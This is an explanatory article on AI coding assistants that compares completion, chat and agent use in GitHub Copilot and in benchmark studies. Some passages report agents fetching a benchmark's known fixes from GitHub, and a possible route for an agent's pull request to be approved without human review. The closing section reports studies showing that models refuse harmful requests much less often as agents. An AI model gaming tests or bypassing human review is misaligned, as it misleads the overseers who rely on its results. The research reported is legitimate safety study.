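# Are AI coding assistants tools or services? Autocomplete, chat and agent use compared

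## What the question means: three uses of a model, and two ideas of what it is

An AI coding assistant is software that uses a language model to write code from what a person supplies, such as a half-finished line, a question in plain English or a screenshot. These assistants came into wide use after 2021, when the code-hosting company GitHub launched Copilot, and were commonplace by 2026. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), based on a survey of more than 30,000 people, reports that 73% of respondents who use coding assistants or agents use them daily.

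The companies that sell coding assistants describe them in two different ways. Microsoft's *Inline suggestions from GitHub Copilot in VS Code* recommends one Copilot feature to programmers who want to "keep writing code" themselves. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* advises users to think of "delegating to a capable colleague". Something that helps people do their own writing is a tool, while a colleague who takes on a task and returns it finished is providing a service. Which description fits depends at least partly on how a person uses the model, and there are three main ways to use one.

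### Completion, chat and agents

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text and code to produce likely continuations of the text it receives. In *How coding agents work*, the programmer Simon Willison gives the example of "the cat sat on the", which a model will almost certainly continue with "mat". If the text is the opening of a Python function, the continuation is code. On its own, a model only produces text, so it cannot open a file or run a program. It also retains nothing between requests.

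Inline completion, or autocomplete, shows a suggested continuation of the code in grey at the cursor while the programmer types. The suggestion enters the file only if the programmer accepts it, either by pressing Tab to take all of it or by taking just the next word or line. Pressing Escape dismisses it.

A chat assistant answers typed questions and requests. The model is still completing text. The surrounding software formats the conversation as a script that stops where the assistant's next line should come, and the model continues it. The person receives an explanation or a block of code and has to do something with it, even if only to copy and paste it.

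A coding agent can act on files and systems directly. Software runs the model in a loop, and whenever the model's output contains a request to read a file, edit it or run a command, the software carries out the request and returns the result to the model as more text. The loop ends when the model produces a final answer instead of another request. In Ark, the research prototype in *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026), the loop takes up only 18 lines of code. Engineers call the functions available to an agent its "tools", as Willison does in *What is agentic engineering?*, but calling them "commands" avoids confusion with the ordinary meaning of "tool".

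The software around the model is called the harness. It gives the model its context (files, instructions and earlier results), carries out the model's actions and sets limits on them. Claude Code is a harness, and the Claude models are separate programs that it calls. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026), a paper on how harnesses change over time, points out that an update to the harness can fundamentally alter an agent's behaviour while the model stays the same, for instance by changing which commands are available or when the loop stops.

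The three uses appeared one after another, but the later ones did not replace the earlier ones. In *The Design Space of LLM-Based AI Coding Assistants*, Lau and Guo (2025) compared the features of 90 assistants, 58 of them industry products and 32 academic prototypes. They found an era of autocomplete in 2021–2022, an era of chat in 2023–2024 and a move toward autonomous agents in 2024–2025. By the time of their analysis in mid-2025, Copilot and two rival editors, Cursor and Windsurf, each offered all three uses in a single program. Lau and Guo worked from documentation, demonstrations and their own trials of some of the products, so their eras describe what companies and researchers built, which may differ from how programmers used it.

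Usage has shifted in the same direction, with some lag. At Cursor, 2.5 times as many people used completion as used agents in March 2025. About a year later, agent users outnumbered completion users two to one, according to company data that InfoQ reported in *Cursor 3 Introduces Agent-First Interface, Moving beyond the IDE Model* (2026). These figures cover only one company's customers, at a time when it was redesigning its product around agents. Chat is still widely used. In Stack Overflow's survey, 66% of AI users worked with coding agents and 63% with chatbots, so many must use both.

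### Tools, services and two other meanings of "service"

A tool is something a person uses to do their own work, while a service is work that someone or something else does for them. A carpenter's saw is a tool, even when a motor supplies nearly all the effort, because the carpenter still decides where each cut goes. Somebody who hires the carpenter is buying a service. They describe the shelf they want, leave most of the details to the carpenter, and may be out while the carpenter works.

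"Service" has two other common meanings, and arguments about coding assistants often slide between them.

In the computer industry, "service" usually refers to where software runs. "Software as a service" is software that a company runs on its own machines and customers use over the internet. Most coding assistants work like this at least in part, since the model runs on the provider's computers even when the harness runs on the programmer's laptop. Richard Stallman, who founded the free software movement, makes the best-known case against such arrangements in *Who Does That Server Really Serve?* He coined the term "service as a software substitute" for using somebody else's server to do a job that your own copy of a program could do.

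Stallman treats a computing job as essentially the user's own if they could do it without contacting anyone else's machine, given free copies of every program it needs, all the data and enough computing power. A free program here is one the user may run, study, change and share. Translating a text passes this test, but buying something from a shop fails because the shop has to take part. Stallman holds that people deserve control over their own computing, and that a server takes it away more thoroughly than ordinary proprietary software does, because the user has no copy of the program to inspect, must hand over the data to get anything done, and cannot stop the operator from changing the program without notice. A rented server is exempt if the renter chooses the software, since the renter then controls what the server does.

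An obvious objection is that the thought experiment assumes programmers have hardware that can run a large model, which many could not afford. Stallman accepts this but denies that it matters, because someone who uses a server for lack of the right machine has still given up control. His argument is therefore about power over the user, and it offers little help to a programmer choosing between the options on sale.

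Stallman's definition also has little to do with who performs the work. The Free Software Foundation, which Stallman also founded, applied the label to Copilot almost at once. Robertson (2021), in *FSF-funded call for white papers on philosophical and legal questions around Copilot*, treated Copilot's status as a service as a software substitute as settled. At the time, Copilot only suggested code to people who were writing it, so it looked like a tool in the carpenter's sense. It was a service only because of where it ran. Conversely, a programmer can run a free harness and a free model on their own computer, which removes Stallman's complaint entirely, and have the resulting agent carry out a whole task while they are away. Stallman's definition covers both servers that send results back and servers that act directly for the user, but it doesn't distinguish between them, and that is the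 distinction at issue between a completion and an agent.

Lawyers distinguish services from products, and the difference affects who pays when something goes wrong. The maker of a defective product can face strict liability, while someone suing over a service usually has to prove carelessness. Strict liability is a duty to compensate even if no one was careless. A court could class an agent as a product even though it does work on a customer's behalf.

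### One bug, three ways

A small fault shows how the work moves. Suppose a company's billing program sets the due date of each invoice to the last day of the month, and finds that day with this Python function:

```python
def last_day(year, month):
    if month == 2:
        return 28
    if month in (4, 6, 9, 11):
        return 30
    return 31
```

The function returns 28 for every February. In a leap year, a customer who pays on 29 February gets a late fee and complains. A year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, except that a year ending in 00 must be divisible by 400. So 2028 is a leap year and 2100 is not.

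With inline completion, the programmer first has to trace the complaint to this function. They then delete the 28 and type a comment saying that February has 29 days in leap years. The assistant suggests in grey text 29 if the year divides by 4 and 28 otherwise, which is right for 2028 but wrong for 2100. The programmer rejects the suggestion by typing on if they remember the century rule, and otherwise accepts it by pressing Tab. In Microsoft's own tutorial, the user finishes by running the new function on a few inputs and comparing the output with the expected answers. Here, that test would miss the mistake unless 2100 was among the inputs.

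With a chat assistant, the programmer pastes in the function and asks why it fails in leap years. A good answer explains the leap-year rule and suggests either writing it out in full or replacing the function with Python's standard calendar library, which already handles the lengths of months. The programmer picks one of these fixes, copies it into the file and runs the tests.

With an agent, the programmer can skip the search. They report that customers who paid on 29 February received late fees, and ask for a fix. Anthropic lists the steps its agent might take when a user asks it to fix failing tests: run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant files, read them, edit them, and run the tests again. In this case the tests would pass at first because none covered leap years, so a sensible run would include adding one that does. The agent might also find a second copy of the faulty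 rule in the code that sends payment reminders, and change that too.

| | Inline completion | Chat assistant | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person types | a comment, or the start of the new line | the function and a question about it | the complaint and a request to fix it |
| The person decides | where the fault lies, what to change, whether to accept the suggestion | what to ask about, which repair to use, where it goes | what to ask for, how much the agent may do without asking, whether to keep the result |
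| The person runs | the function and the tests | the function and the tests | possibly nothing, since the agent can run the tests |
| The person checks | a line or a few lines, before they enter the file | an explanation and a block of code, before copying it | each action, or the finished changes, or neither |

Aalto University's *AI Coding Tools and Contemporary Software Engineering*, a page of course material, makes a similar comparison using the task of adding error handling to a small program. A chat assistant might list the likely failures, an assistant in the editor might suggest a local change, and an agent might inspect the project, run the tests and propose a patch. The course treats all three as ways of augmenting a programmer's skills because somebody still has to decide whether the change fits the problem. Somebody does, but a customer who hires a carpenter also has to decide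 whether the shelf is the one they wanted. The customer makes the final judgment whether the assistant is a tool or a service, so the comparison needs more specific questions.

### Five questions

The billing bug suggests five.

1. Who decides what to do? With completion the programmer chose the very line to change. The agent's user chose only a complaint to resolve, and the request leaves open whether "fix" includes correcting the invoices already in the database.
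2. Who decides how? Someone or something has to settle on the short rule, the full rule or the calendar library. An agent is not the only use in which the model's output can settle this. In an example from GitHub's documentation, the programmer types the opening of a function for counting the days between two dates, and Copilot suggests the entire body. The programmer keeps a veto, but the method came from the model.
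3. Who carries it out? A person presses Tab or pastes the code, or else the harness edits the file and runs the commands.
4. Who checks the work before it takes effect? The timing matters because some actions are hard to take back. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, so the user can restore an earlier version, but Anthropic warns that these copies cannot reverse actions on remote systems such as databases and deployments. A bad edit to the function can wait for an afternoon review. A bad rewrite of ten thousand stored invoices cannot.
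5. Who answers for damage? If the repair is wrong and customers pay fees they did not owe, the loss could fall on the programmer, the employer, the provider or the customers themselves. Nothing in the sequence of keystrokes determines which. That depends on workplace rules, contracts and law.

The answers can vary independently. A programmer may specify the method in detail but not watch the agent carry it out, or may let the agent choose the method but inspect every edit. In both cases, the provider's contract may make the user bear the whole loss.

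### Why the label matters

People who call an assistant a tool tend to hold its user responsible for mistakes. In their view, if the short leap-year rule gets into the billing program, the programmer who pressed Tab made the mistake, much as a carpenter is responsible for a crooked cut unless the saw was defective. People who call the assistant a service tend to expect the supplier to take responsibility for the work. Courts and contracts don't have to follow either expectation, but managers and users act on them long before a dispute reaches that stage.

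The label also affects how much oversight seems necessary. A person supervises a hand tool by using it, but work that someone else does needs separate supervision, and somebody has to set aside time for it. Lau and Guo identify this as the main difficulty in designing for agents: several of them may edit different parts of a project and finish at unpredictable moments, and a human has to review edits that may clash. An organisation that thinks of its agents as tools may never schedule that review because it assumes the person at the keyboard has been watching.

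Developers also vary widely in how much of their coding they leave to agents. *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026), by the software company JetBrains, reports a survey of over 15,000 professional developers conducted between May and July 2026. On average, they said that agents wrote about 47% of their code outright, and that they wrote 38% with some AI assistance and 27% by hand. (The shares add up to more than 100% because respondents chose ranges and JetBrains averaged the midpoints.) Around 22% of developers got more than four-fifths of their code from agents, while another 23%, whom JetBrains calls manual coders, still wrote about three-quarters of theirs unaided.

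These are self-reports about who produced the code, which JetBrains distinguishes from software development as a whole. A developer whose agent wrote every line may have spent the day writing specifications, reading changes and rejecting some of them. One programmer quoted by InfoQ found reviewing, testing and switching between tasks so tiring that concentrating became practically impossible. Whether those hours count as doing the work or supervising someone else's depends on how one describes the assistant, and so does any estimate of the labour it has saved.

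## GitHub Copilot: completion, chat and an agent in one product

GitHub Copilot began as a completion feature for code editors and has since gained a chat assistant and several coding agents. A programmer can use all of them on the same project. Comparing them shows what a company has to build around a language model so that it can finish tasks as well as suggest code.

The earliest assistant of this kind that Lau and Guo found was Tabnine, which used OpenAI's GPT-2 model to complete fragments of code in 2019. OpenAI then trained Codex, a version of its larger GPT-3 model, on code, and GitHub built Copilot on it in 2021. Copilot gained over a million paying users in its first two years. GitHub added chat in 2023, after ChatGPT had made conversation a familiar way to use a model. Agent mode, which edits files and runs commands from the editor's chat panel, was still in preview in March 2025,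 according to Visual Studio Magazine's *New VS Code Release Polishes Experimental GitHub Copilot Agent Mode* (2025). Later that year, GitHub added an agent that works on its own servers. This agent was formerly called Copilot coding agent and is now Copilot cloud agent, according to GitHub's *Research, plan, and iterate on code changes with Copilot cloud agent*.

These additions have made the product hard to classify. *Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025) separates "copilots", which assist developers but "are not in command", from agents. It puts GitHub Copilot in the first group and lists it as unable to act autonomously, although agent mode was already in preview. That description no longer fits what GitHub sells, but it was a fair account of how people used Copilot at the time. All 20 of the study's participants used it every week, and none had tried a coding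 agent.

### Completion: filling a gap in the code

According to GitHub's *Application card* for inline suggestions, the editor gathers the code around the cursor as the programmer types, adds snippets from other open files and sends it all to a model as one piece of text. The model returns a suggestion. Filters check it for insecure code and, depending on the settings, for matches with public code, and then the editor displays the result.

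The code after the cursor can matter as much as the code before it. In the billing program's date function, the lines below the February rule return 30 and 31, which is good evidence that the missing line should return a number of days rather than, say, a date. An ordinary language model can't easily use that evidence because it learns to predict each word from the words before it.

Fill-in-the-middle training gets around this by rearranging the training text. Suppose the training data includes a small function:

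```python
def area(width, height):
    result = width * height
    return result
```

The model's developers cut out the second line and move it to the end, with markers to separate the pieces:

```
(before the gap)   def area(width, height):
(after the gap)        return result
(the gap)              result = width * height
```

The model still learns by predicting what comes next, but when it reaches the missing line it already has the code from both sides. Once it has trained on enough examples like this, a harness can supply the code before the cursor, the code after it and the marker that introduces the gap, and the model will continue with the missing code. Without the final line, a model would have little basis for naming the variable `result`. It might produce `return width * height`, which correctly finishes the function but leaves a useless line below it.

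Besides suggesting code at the cursor, Copilot can now predict where the programmer will want to make the next change and what that change should be, including a deletion. If the programmer corrects the leap-year rule in one place, Copilot might point to a second copy of the faulty rule further down the file. This slightly weakens the case for calling completion a tool, because the programmer chooses the line for a suggestion at the cursor but may not have thought of the place where Copilot predicts an edit.

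Code completion needs a fast model, because a suggestion is of little use if it arrives after the programmer has typed the line. Larger models generally take longer to produce each word. Chen and colleagues describe Copilot as combining a "faster, light-weight" model for completion with a choice of models for chat. When GitHub evaluates completion models, it tracks delay and computing cost alongside quality. It also tries new models on some of its users and measures how often they accept the suggestions. Acceptance is an imperfect measure, since it would count in the model's favour if a programmer accepted the short leap-year rule without noticing the mistake. GitHub's other checks include test suites with known correct outputs.

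For completion, the harness restricts the model to predicting an edit within a set window of code instead of giving a free-form answer.

### Chat: assembling the question

A question typed into Copilot Chat is only part of what the model receives. GitHub's *Application card* for Copilot Chat lists the material that the harness may add:

- the name of the project's repository, which is the store of its files and their history
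- the files the programmer has open
- the earlier turns of the conversation
- a file of standing instructions for the project, if it has one
- web search results, if an administrator allows them

The earlier turns are necessary because the model retains nothing between requests. Suppose the programmer asks why the date function fails in leap years, gets an answer, and then types "does that work for 2100?" The second question is meaningless on its own, so the harness sends the first question and its answer with it, and the model continues the whole exchange.

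The programmer therefore influences the answer partly by accident, through whatever happens to be open. Copilot's Spaces feature lets programmers collect relevant files and notes deliberately, but GitHub warns that the model processes only part of a Space's contents. An answer may overlook a company's rule about invoices simply because the rule wasn't included in the request.

For some time, Copilot Chat had separate modes for asking and editing. Ask mode was ordinary chat. In edit mode, as GitHub described it, the programmer chose a set of files and requested a change. Copilot then decided which of those files to alter, and the programmer applied or discarded the proposed edits file by file. Programmers no longer had to copy and paste the code themselves, but they still limited which files could change and approved the edits.

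This middle option has largely disappeared from VS Code, Microsoft's code editor. In early 2026 Microsoft hid edit mode by default because agent mode "now handles everything edit mode can do", according to a changelog that CoCalc reproduces. Microsoft later deprecated edit mode and scheduled its removal for version 1.125, NT Compatible reported. Ask mode remains, but it now runs as an agent too, according to Visual Studio Code's *February 2026 (version 1.110)* (2026). It is defined by a set of commands, a prompt and a language model, and users can write their own definitions. In current versions of the editor, the difference between asking a question and delegating a task is therefore largely a matter of configuration.

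Microsoft's changes are consistent with the shift at Cursor, where agent use overtook completion between 2025 and 2026. But they don't show how many Copilot users also switched to agents, since a company can retire a mode because it is redundant, even if it is still popular.

### Agent mode: putting the model in a loop

Written out, the agent loop is short:

```
context = goal + instructions + list of available commands

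while time remains:
    output = model(context)

    if output requests no action:
        show output to the user and stop

    if the action needs permission and the user refuses:
        result = "the user refused"
    else:
        result = run(action)

    context = context + output + result

report that time ran out
```

The line `output = model(context)` is the same operation that produces an answer in chat. The model "chooses" an action only in that its output names one, which ordinary software then carries out.

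In the billing example, the context at first contains the complaint about late fees, the instructions and the list of commands. The model might first output a request to search the project for "late fee". The harness runs the search and adds the names of the matching files to the context. On the next pass, the model might request to open one of those files, and a few passes later it might output an edit to the February rule. If the edit contains a typing error and the tests fail, the harness adds the error message to the context too, so the model can correct the error in its next output.

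A programmer using chat can get the same result by doing the harness's steps by hand. They copy the suggested code into the file, run the tests and paste any error message back into the conversation. Automating those steps saves effort, but it also removes several points at which the programmer would have seen what was happening. For example, they would probably have noticed that the search found a second program that charges late fees.

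### What the harness adds

The loop would be weak and dangerous without the harness, which supplies the commands that make it useful and provides much of its safety by blocking others.

Copilot's agents differ in what they can access. Copilot CLI, an agent that runs in a terminal window on the programmer's computer, can by default access only the folder where the programmer started it and its subfolders, and must ask for permission to go further. The cloud agent can access a single repository, and a firewall restricts its internet connections. GitHub's *Application card* for Copilot's agents describes these limits, which apply whichever model is running.

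Permission prompts restrict individual actions. Copilot CLI asks before it modifies a file or runs a command that may be dangerous. GitHub states in one part of the card that all such actions require explicit permission, but explains elsewhere that users can grant every permission at once, and typically will when they want the agent to finish a task alone. VS Code similarly lets users pick one of three permission levels for each session: Default, Bypass Approvals and Autopilot (GitHub, 2026). Under Autopilot, the agent approves its own actions and retries after errors. The same user, model and request can therefore produce a closely supervised session or an unsupervised one, depending on a setting chosen at the start.

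Test results give the model information beyond its own earlier output. The cloud agent can run a project's automated tests, and by default it also scans its new code for security faults, exposed passwords and outside packages with known vulnerabilities. It then runs Copilot code review, a separate feature that comments on proposed changes, and tries to fix any problems before it finishes. These checks can catch many problems, but the billing program's tests would have passed with the original bug because none covered a leap year. GitHub warns that Copilot code review can miss problems, particularly in large or complex changes, and can report problems that do not exist.

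The last addition is a stopping rule. The agent stops when the model gives a final answer instead of requesting another action, though the fix may still be wrong. If the model keeps going, the cloud agent has a limit of 59 minutes per session, and GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* advises users to break longer jobs into smaller tasks.

### Where "the same model" is literally true

In May 2025, GitHub (2025) made OpenAI's GPT-4.1 the default model for chat, edit mode and agent mode. Unless they had changed the settings, a programmer who asked about the leap-year bug in chat and then switched to agent mode to have it fixed was using the same model for both, and only the harness differed.

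Three months later, GitHub's *Copilot code completion now uses the GPT-4.1 Copilot model* (2025) announced a special version of GPT-4.1 for inline suggestions. GitHub had refined it with reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards preferred outputs, to make its suggestions more relevant. Completion and chat no longer used the same model, though the two models had a common origin and almost the same name. GitHub's *Changing the AI model for Copilot Chat* explained that a user's choice of chat model did not carry over to completion.

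GitHub has since retired GPT-4.1 from all of Copilot, effective 1 June 2026 (*GPT-4.1 deprecated*, 2026). Copilot still separates completion from its other modes. In July 2026, GitHub listed about 25 models that Copilot could use, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.7 Code, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It described the hosting of inline suggestions separately, and its card for that feature specifies models fine-tuned (given extra training) for the task. *Supported AI models in Copilot* uses a single list for the other modes, with columns showing which modes each model is available in.

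| Copilot feature | Where it works | What the model's output can lead to | Who picks the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inline suggestions | the editor | an edit, once the user accepts it | mainly GitHub, from specialised models |
| Ask mode | the chat panel | an answer | the user |
| Agent mode | the chat panel | edited files and commands run on the user's computer | the user |
| Copilot CLI | a terminal window | edited files and commands run on the user's computer | the user |
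| Cloud agent | GitHub's servers | changes on a separate copy of the code, and a request to merge them | the user, in some cases |
| Code review | proposed changes on GitHub | comments and, if administrators allow it, an approval | GitHub |

Even in agent mode, one session may use more than one model. Organisations can connect Copilot to an outside supplier's model, which then handles the main conversation. Some steps, such as applying an edit to a file, may still run on models that GitHub has built into Copilot for the purpose.

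The same model can serve both chat and agent mode, so the model can't explain why chat seems like a tool and an agent seems like a service. Most of that difference comes from the harness. The model still matters, because a loop only helps if the model's outputs are good enough to build on. Chen and colleagues attribute the arrival of coding agents largely to advances in the models. If GitHub had put GPT-2 in the same loop in 2019, the result would technically have been an agent, but it would have been useless for nearly any task.

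### The cloud agent

The cloud agent is the part of Copilot that most resembles hiring someone. A programmer can open an issue (a written bug report or request) and assign it to Copilot. GitHub then sets up a temporary computing environment where the agent can read and edit the code and run tests. The agent saves its changes on a branch, a parallel version of the code that leaves the main version untouched. When it has finished, it can open a pull request, a proposal to merge the changes into the main version, for the project's members to review. If a reviewer wants changes, they can leave a comment for Copilot, and the agent starts work again.

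Agent mode in the editor changes files on the programmer's own computer, where the programmer can watch it work. The cloud agent can work without step-by-step supervision, but it cannot push its changes directly to the main version of the code, so somebody can inspect the result before it takes effect.

Users can also intervene earlier. GitHub's *Research, plan, and code with Copilot cloud agent* (2026) describes an option to request a plan and approve it before the agent writes any code. This lets the programmer choose the method. In the billing example, the plan might propose replacing the date function with Python's calendar library, and the programmer could ask for the full leap-year rule instead. With an automation, the programmer doesn't even choose each task, because the agent starts on a schedule or whenever someone opens an issue. The only human decision is to set up the automation.

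GitHub says in its overview that the agent can work "just like a human developer", but in its application card it advises customers to "use the cloud agent as a tool, not a replacement". It means that people should review and test what the agent produces. That is sensible advice, but customers also check a carpenter's work, so the need for review doesn't make the agent a tool.

GitHub's records are divided as well. They list Copilot as the author of each commit (a saved set of changes) that the agent makes, and the person who started the task as co-author. GitHub's release notes, which list the changes in a new version of a program, used to credit the agent's pull requests to Copilot alone. Since June 2026 they have named the developer first, "with" Copilot, so that developers get recognition for "the work you do with Copilot cloud agent", as GitHub's *Generated release notes credit you for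 Copilot pull requests* (2026) puts it. The same announcement describes the agent as opening the pull request "on your behalf", which is how people normally talk about a service.

For security, GitHub treats Copilot's cloud agent like an outside contributor to an open-source project. Many projects have automated jobs that run whenever someone proposes a change, and some of those jobs can access passwords or alter the repository. When the agent submits code, the jobs wait until a person with write access approves them. Because this wait delays test results, GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) introduced a setting that lets administrators remove it. GitHub warns that doing so could let unreviewed code written by Copilot gain write access to the repository.

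### Who may approve the agent's pull request

Many teams require at least one approval before anyone can merge a pull request, and GitHub does not let authors approve their own. This ensures that a second person has at least had the chance to look at the change. The cloud agent could have provided a way around the rule, because Copilot is the author on record and the programmer who requested the work might have counted as an independent reviewer.

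GitHub doesn't allow this. If a repository requires approvals, the requester's approval of a Copilot pull request "won't count toward the required number", according to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, and another reviewer has to approve it. The requester can still press the approve button, according to a related GitHub page. If Ana assigns the billing bug to Copilot and is happy with the fix, she still needs her colleague Ben to approve it. When counting approvals, GitHub treats Ana as an author who has used a tool, not as a customer checking a supplier's work.

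The restriction applies only where a repository requires approvals. A programmer working alone without that requirement can merge the agent's changes whether or not they have read them carefully. According to GitHub's documentation from spring 2026, the agent itself could not approve or merge a pull request.

Copilot code review is a separate feature. In August 2026, GitHub (2026) extended its automatic reviews to pull requests written by bots, including the cloud agent. A few days later, GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced that Copilot could submit approvals that count toward a repository's required number. These approvals are in preview and off by default. Administrators can turn them on and choose which files they cover, and a Copilot approval lapses if someone adds new commits, as a human reviewer's would.

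GitHub did not specify in the September announcement whether Copilot's approval can count as a required approval for a pull request that Copilot's own agent wrote. If it can, a team that requires one approval could merge Ana's fix without Ben ever seeing it. That would seem to go against the advice in GitHub's application card to use Copilot code review "to supplement human reviews, not to replace them". Until GitHub clarifies this, a team that wants a second person to read the agent's work can leave Copilot approvals switched off.

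## Experiments that compare the interfaces

GitHub Copilot can run the same model as a chat assistant or as an agent. To measure how much the interface affects the finished work, researchers would ideally give similar people the same model and tasks through different interfaces. Few experiments do this. Others change the model along with the interface, or keep the model constant but have no human participants.

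### Completion and chat in RealHumanEval

*The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared completion with chat by asking 243 people, most of them computing students, to write code in a web-based editor. Each person had 35 minutes to finish as many short tasks as possible, such as solving interview-style puzzles, reorganising tables of data or extending half-written code. One group worked without AI, three groups had completion and four had chat.

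The researchers used models that continue a text for completion, and the conversational versions of the same models for chat. They had three matched pairs, two from different sizes of Meta's open-weight CodeLlama and one from OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The newer GPT-4o appeared only in chat, in a group that the researchers added later without random assignment.

People without AI took 400 seconds per task on average. Those with GPT-3.5 took 78 seconds less, those with the larger CodeLlama took 64 seconds less, and those with the smaller CodeLlama took 10 seconds more. Only the GPT-3.5 difference was statistically significant, and no group with AI completed significantly more tasks than the group without it.

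Within each pair, people performed about equally well with completion and chat, but they rated chat as significantly more helpful. Most groups had only 25 to 35 people, so the study could easily have missed a modest difference in speed. It does show that people's opinion of an interface poorly predicts how much faster it makes them.

Acceptance rates can mislead in a similar way. GitHub uses them to compare completion models, but participants accepted 9% of suggestions from the smaller CodeLlama model and 5% from the larger, more useful one, though this difference could be due to chance. Whether participants had asked for a suggestion mattered more. They were three to ten times as likely to accept one they had requested with a keystroke as one that appeared unprompted. Some complained that unprompted suggestions broke their train of thought, whereas chat users complained about long explanations.

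Users of both interfaces also complained that the assistant had too little context. The researchers had deliberately given the models no task description beyond what participants typed, so participants had to supply information about the task and test the output themselves. An agent's harness can do much of that work.

### A model working alone, with and without a loop

In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) tested one model with and without an interactive interface on SWE-bench, a collection of real software issues reported on GitHub. A fix counts as correct if it passes the project's tests. A non-interactive model has to write its fix without trying anything out. SWE-agent put the model in a loop, with special commands for searching the project, viewing and editing files, and running tests.

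SWE-agent solved 12.5% of the issues on the first attempt and 87.7% of HumanEvalFix, a set of much smaller repair tasks. Both scores far exceeded the previous best by non-interactive models. With the billing bug, a model that had only the complaint about late fees would have to guess which function was wrong.

Yang and colleagues gave much of the credit to their special commands, arguing that models need software designed for them, just as programmers benefit from a good code editor. Later systems make those commands look less important. Mini-SWE-agent, a stripped-down successor, gives the model only a general-purpose command line. Agentless replaces the open-ended loop with fixed stages of finding the fault, repairing it and checking the repair. It still gets competitive results, according to *SWE-MILE* (2026), a paper about training coding agents.

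Agentless also shows that two of the five questions from the billing example, how much the model decides and how much the user takes part, can have different answers. Its designers fixed the order of work in advance, so the model decides much less about how to proceed than it would in SWE-agent. But the user can be just as absent as with SWE-agent, because a system that follows a script can still do a whole job for someone.

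### One current model in three harnesses

Companies that sell agents often credit their harness with higher scores, and public rankings seem to support this claim. *Position* (2026), a paper criticising coding benchmarks, cites a leaderboard on which Claude Opus 4.6 scored at least 20 percentage points higher in some harnesses than in others.

Such gaps are hard to interpret because a model's output varies between runs even when nothing else changes. Liu and Han (2026) measured this variation in *What Does a Harness Buy?* They tested seven models, of which Claude Opus 5.5 was the most capable, on SWE-bench Verified, a checked selection of SWE-bench issues. They ran the models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, then repeated many of the runs without changing anything.

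| Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest tasks solved, out of 45 | 36, 37 and 36 in three runs | 38 | 37 |
| Share of 391 other tasks solved | 95.1% | 93.4% | 93.1% |
| Average cost per attempt at a hard task | $0.42 | $0.39 | $0.39 |

On the hardest tasks, the harnesses' scores were within two tasks of one another. Claude Code led by about two points on the other tasks, but the lead was not significant after Liu and Han corrected for multiple comparisons. The harnesses differ greatly. At every step, Claude Code sends the model about 16,600 tokens (the word fragments that models process) of instructions and command descriptions, while mini-SWE-agent sends about 800.

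Across all seven models, switching the harness changed the outcome of 13% of the hard tasks at the median, the same share as rerunning the same harness. Switching the model changed 26%. Each model also tended to edit the same files regardless of the harness.

There were exceptions. With Qwen3.8-27B, a mid-sized open model, OpenCode's solve rate was 8 to 9 points lower than that of the other two harnesses, probably because OpenCode did not prompt the model to continue when a response reached its maximum length. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard tasks. GLM-5.3-Flash cost three to four times as much to run in Claude Code as in OpenCode, with no detectable gain in tasks solved.

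In early runs with web access, the DeepSeek and Qwen agents fetched the project's actual fix from GitHub in 71% of attempts. Liu and Han discarded those runs and blocked all connections except the one to the model. A programmer might welcome an agent that finds an existing fix, but a benchmark score obtained that way is weak evidence that the agent can write one.

Results were similar for longer jobs. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) describes a test of agents on chains of requests, each building on the same project. Four models attempted 58 chains in mini-SWE-agent and in three other harnesses, including OpenAI's Codex CLI. None of the other three harnesses raised any model's success rate above its result in mini-SWE-agent.

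Harnesses may still differ in how they fail. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three harnesses on 50 command-line tasks and found that each harness had characteristic failures that recurred with both models. Goose typically failed through faulty reasoning, OpenHands through poor checking or running out of turns, and OpenCode by idling until time ran out. Someone waiting at a keyboard would experience an agent that idles differently from one that quickly gives a wrong answer, even if both score zero.

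These studies kept the model constant and compared only agent harnesses, so the small differences they found don't contradict the large gain that Yang and colleagues found from making a model interactive. The results suggest that once a capable model can read files, edit them and run commands, further refinements to the harness add little to the model's success rate. The agents worked unattended, so the benchmarks could not measure how much permission prompts or readable summaries help users.

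### Refusing in words and refusing to act

The interface can also affect whether a model does a task at all. Providers train models to refuse harmful requests, and most tests of that training look at what the models write in chat. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the same harmful requests in chat and in a setting where the models could issue commands (*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*).

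| Model | Refusal rate in chat | Refusal rate as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 29.5% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 72.5% | 45.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.1% | 53.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2% | 60.7% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5% | 67.3% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5% | 78.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8% | 79.4% |

Every model refused less often as an agent than in chat, and the size of the drop was hard to predict from the model's behaviour in chat. The two Llama models had similar refusal rates in chat, but the smaller one refused almost nothing as an agent. Refusals also fell in all eight models when the harness listed the available commands but still required an answer in words.

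The researchers tested the same models in chat and as agents, but scored the two differently. A second model judged the chat replies, while software checked the agents' output for the relevant commands. All eight models were open-weight and modest in size, and the researchers switched off step-by-step reasoning where they could, so the rates may not apply to the strongest commercial models.

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, found a similar gap in five open-weight models, one of which was among the eight above. Depending on the model, 10% to 52% of the harmful requests refused in chat led to an unsafe command when commands were available. Stressing safety in the harness's instructions narrowed the gap but did not close it. For Llama-3.1-70B, the share was 37% with neutral instructions and 11% with the safety instructions.

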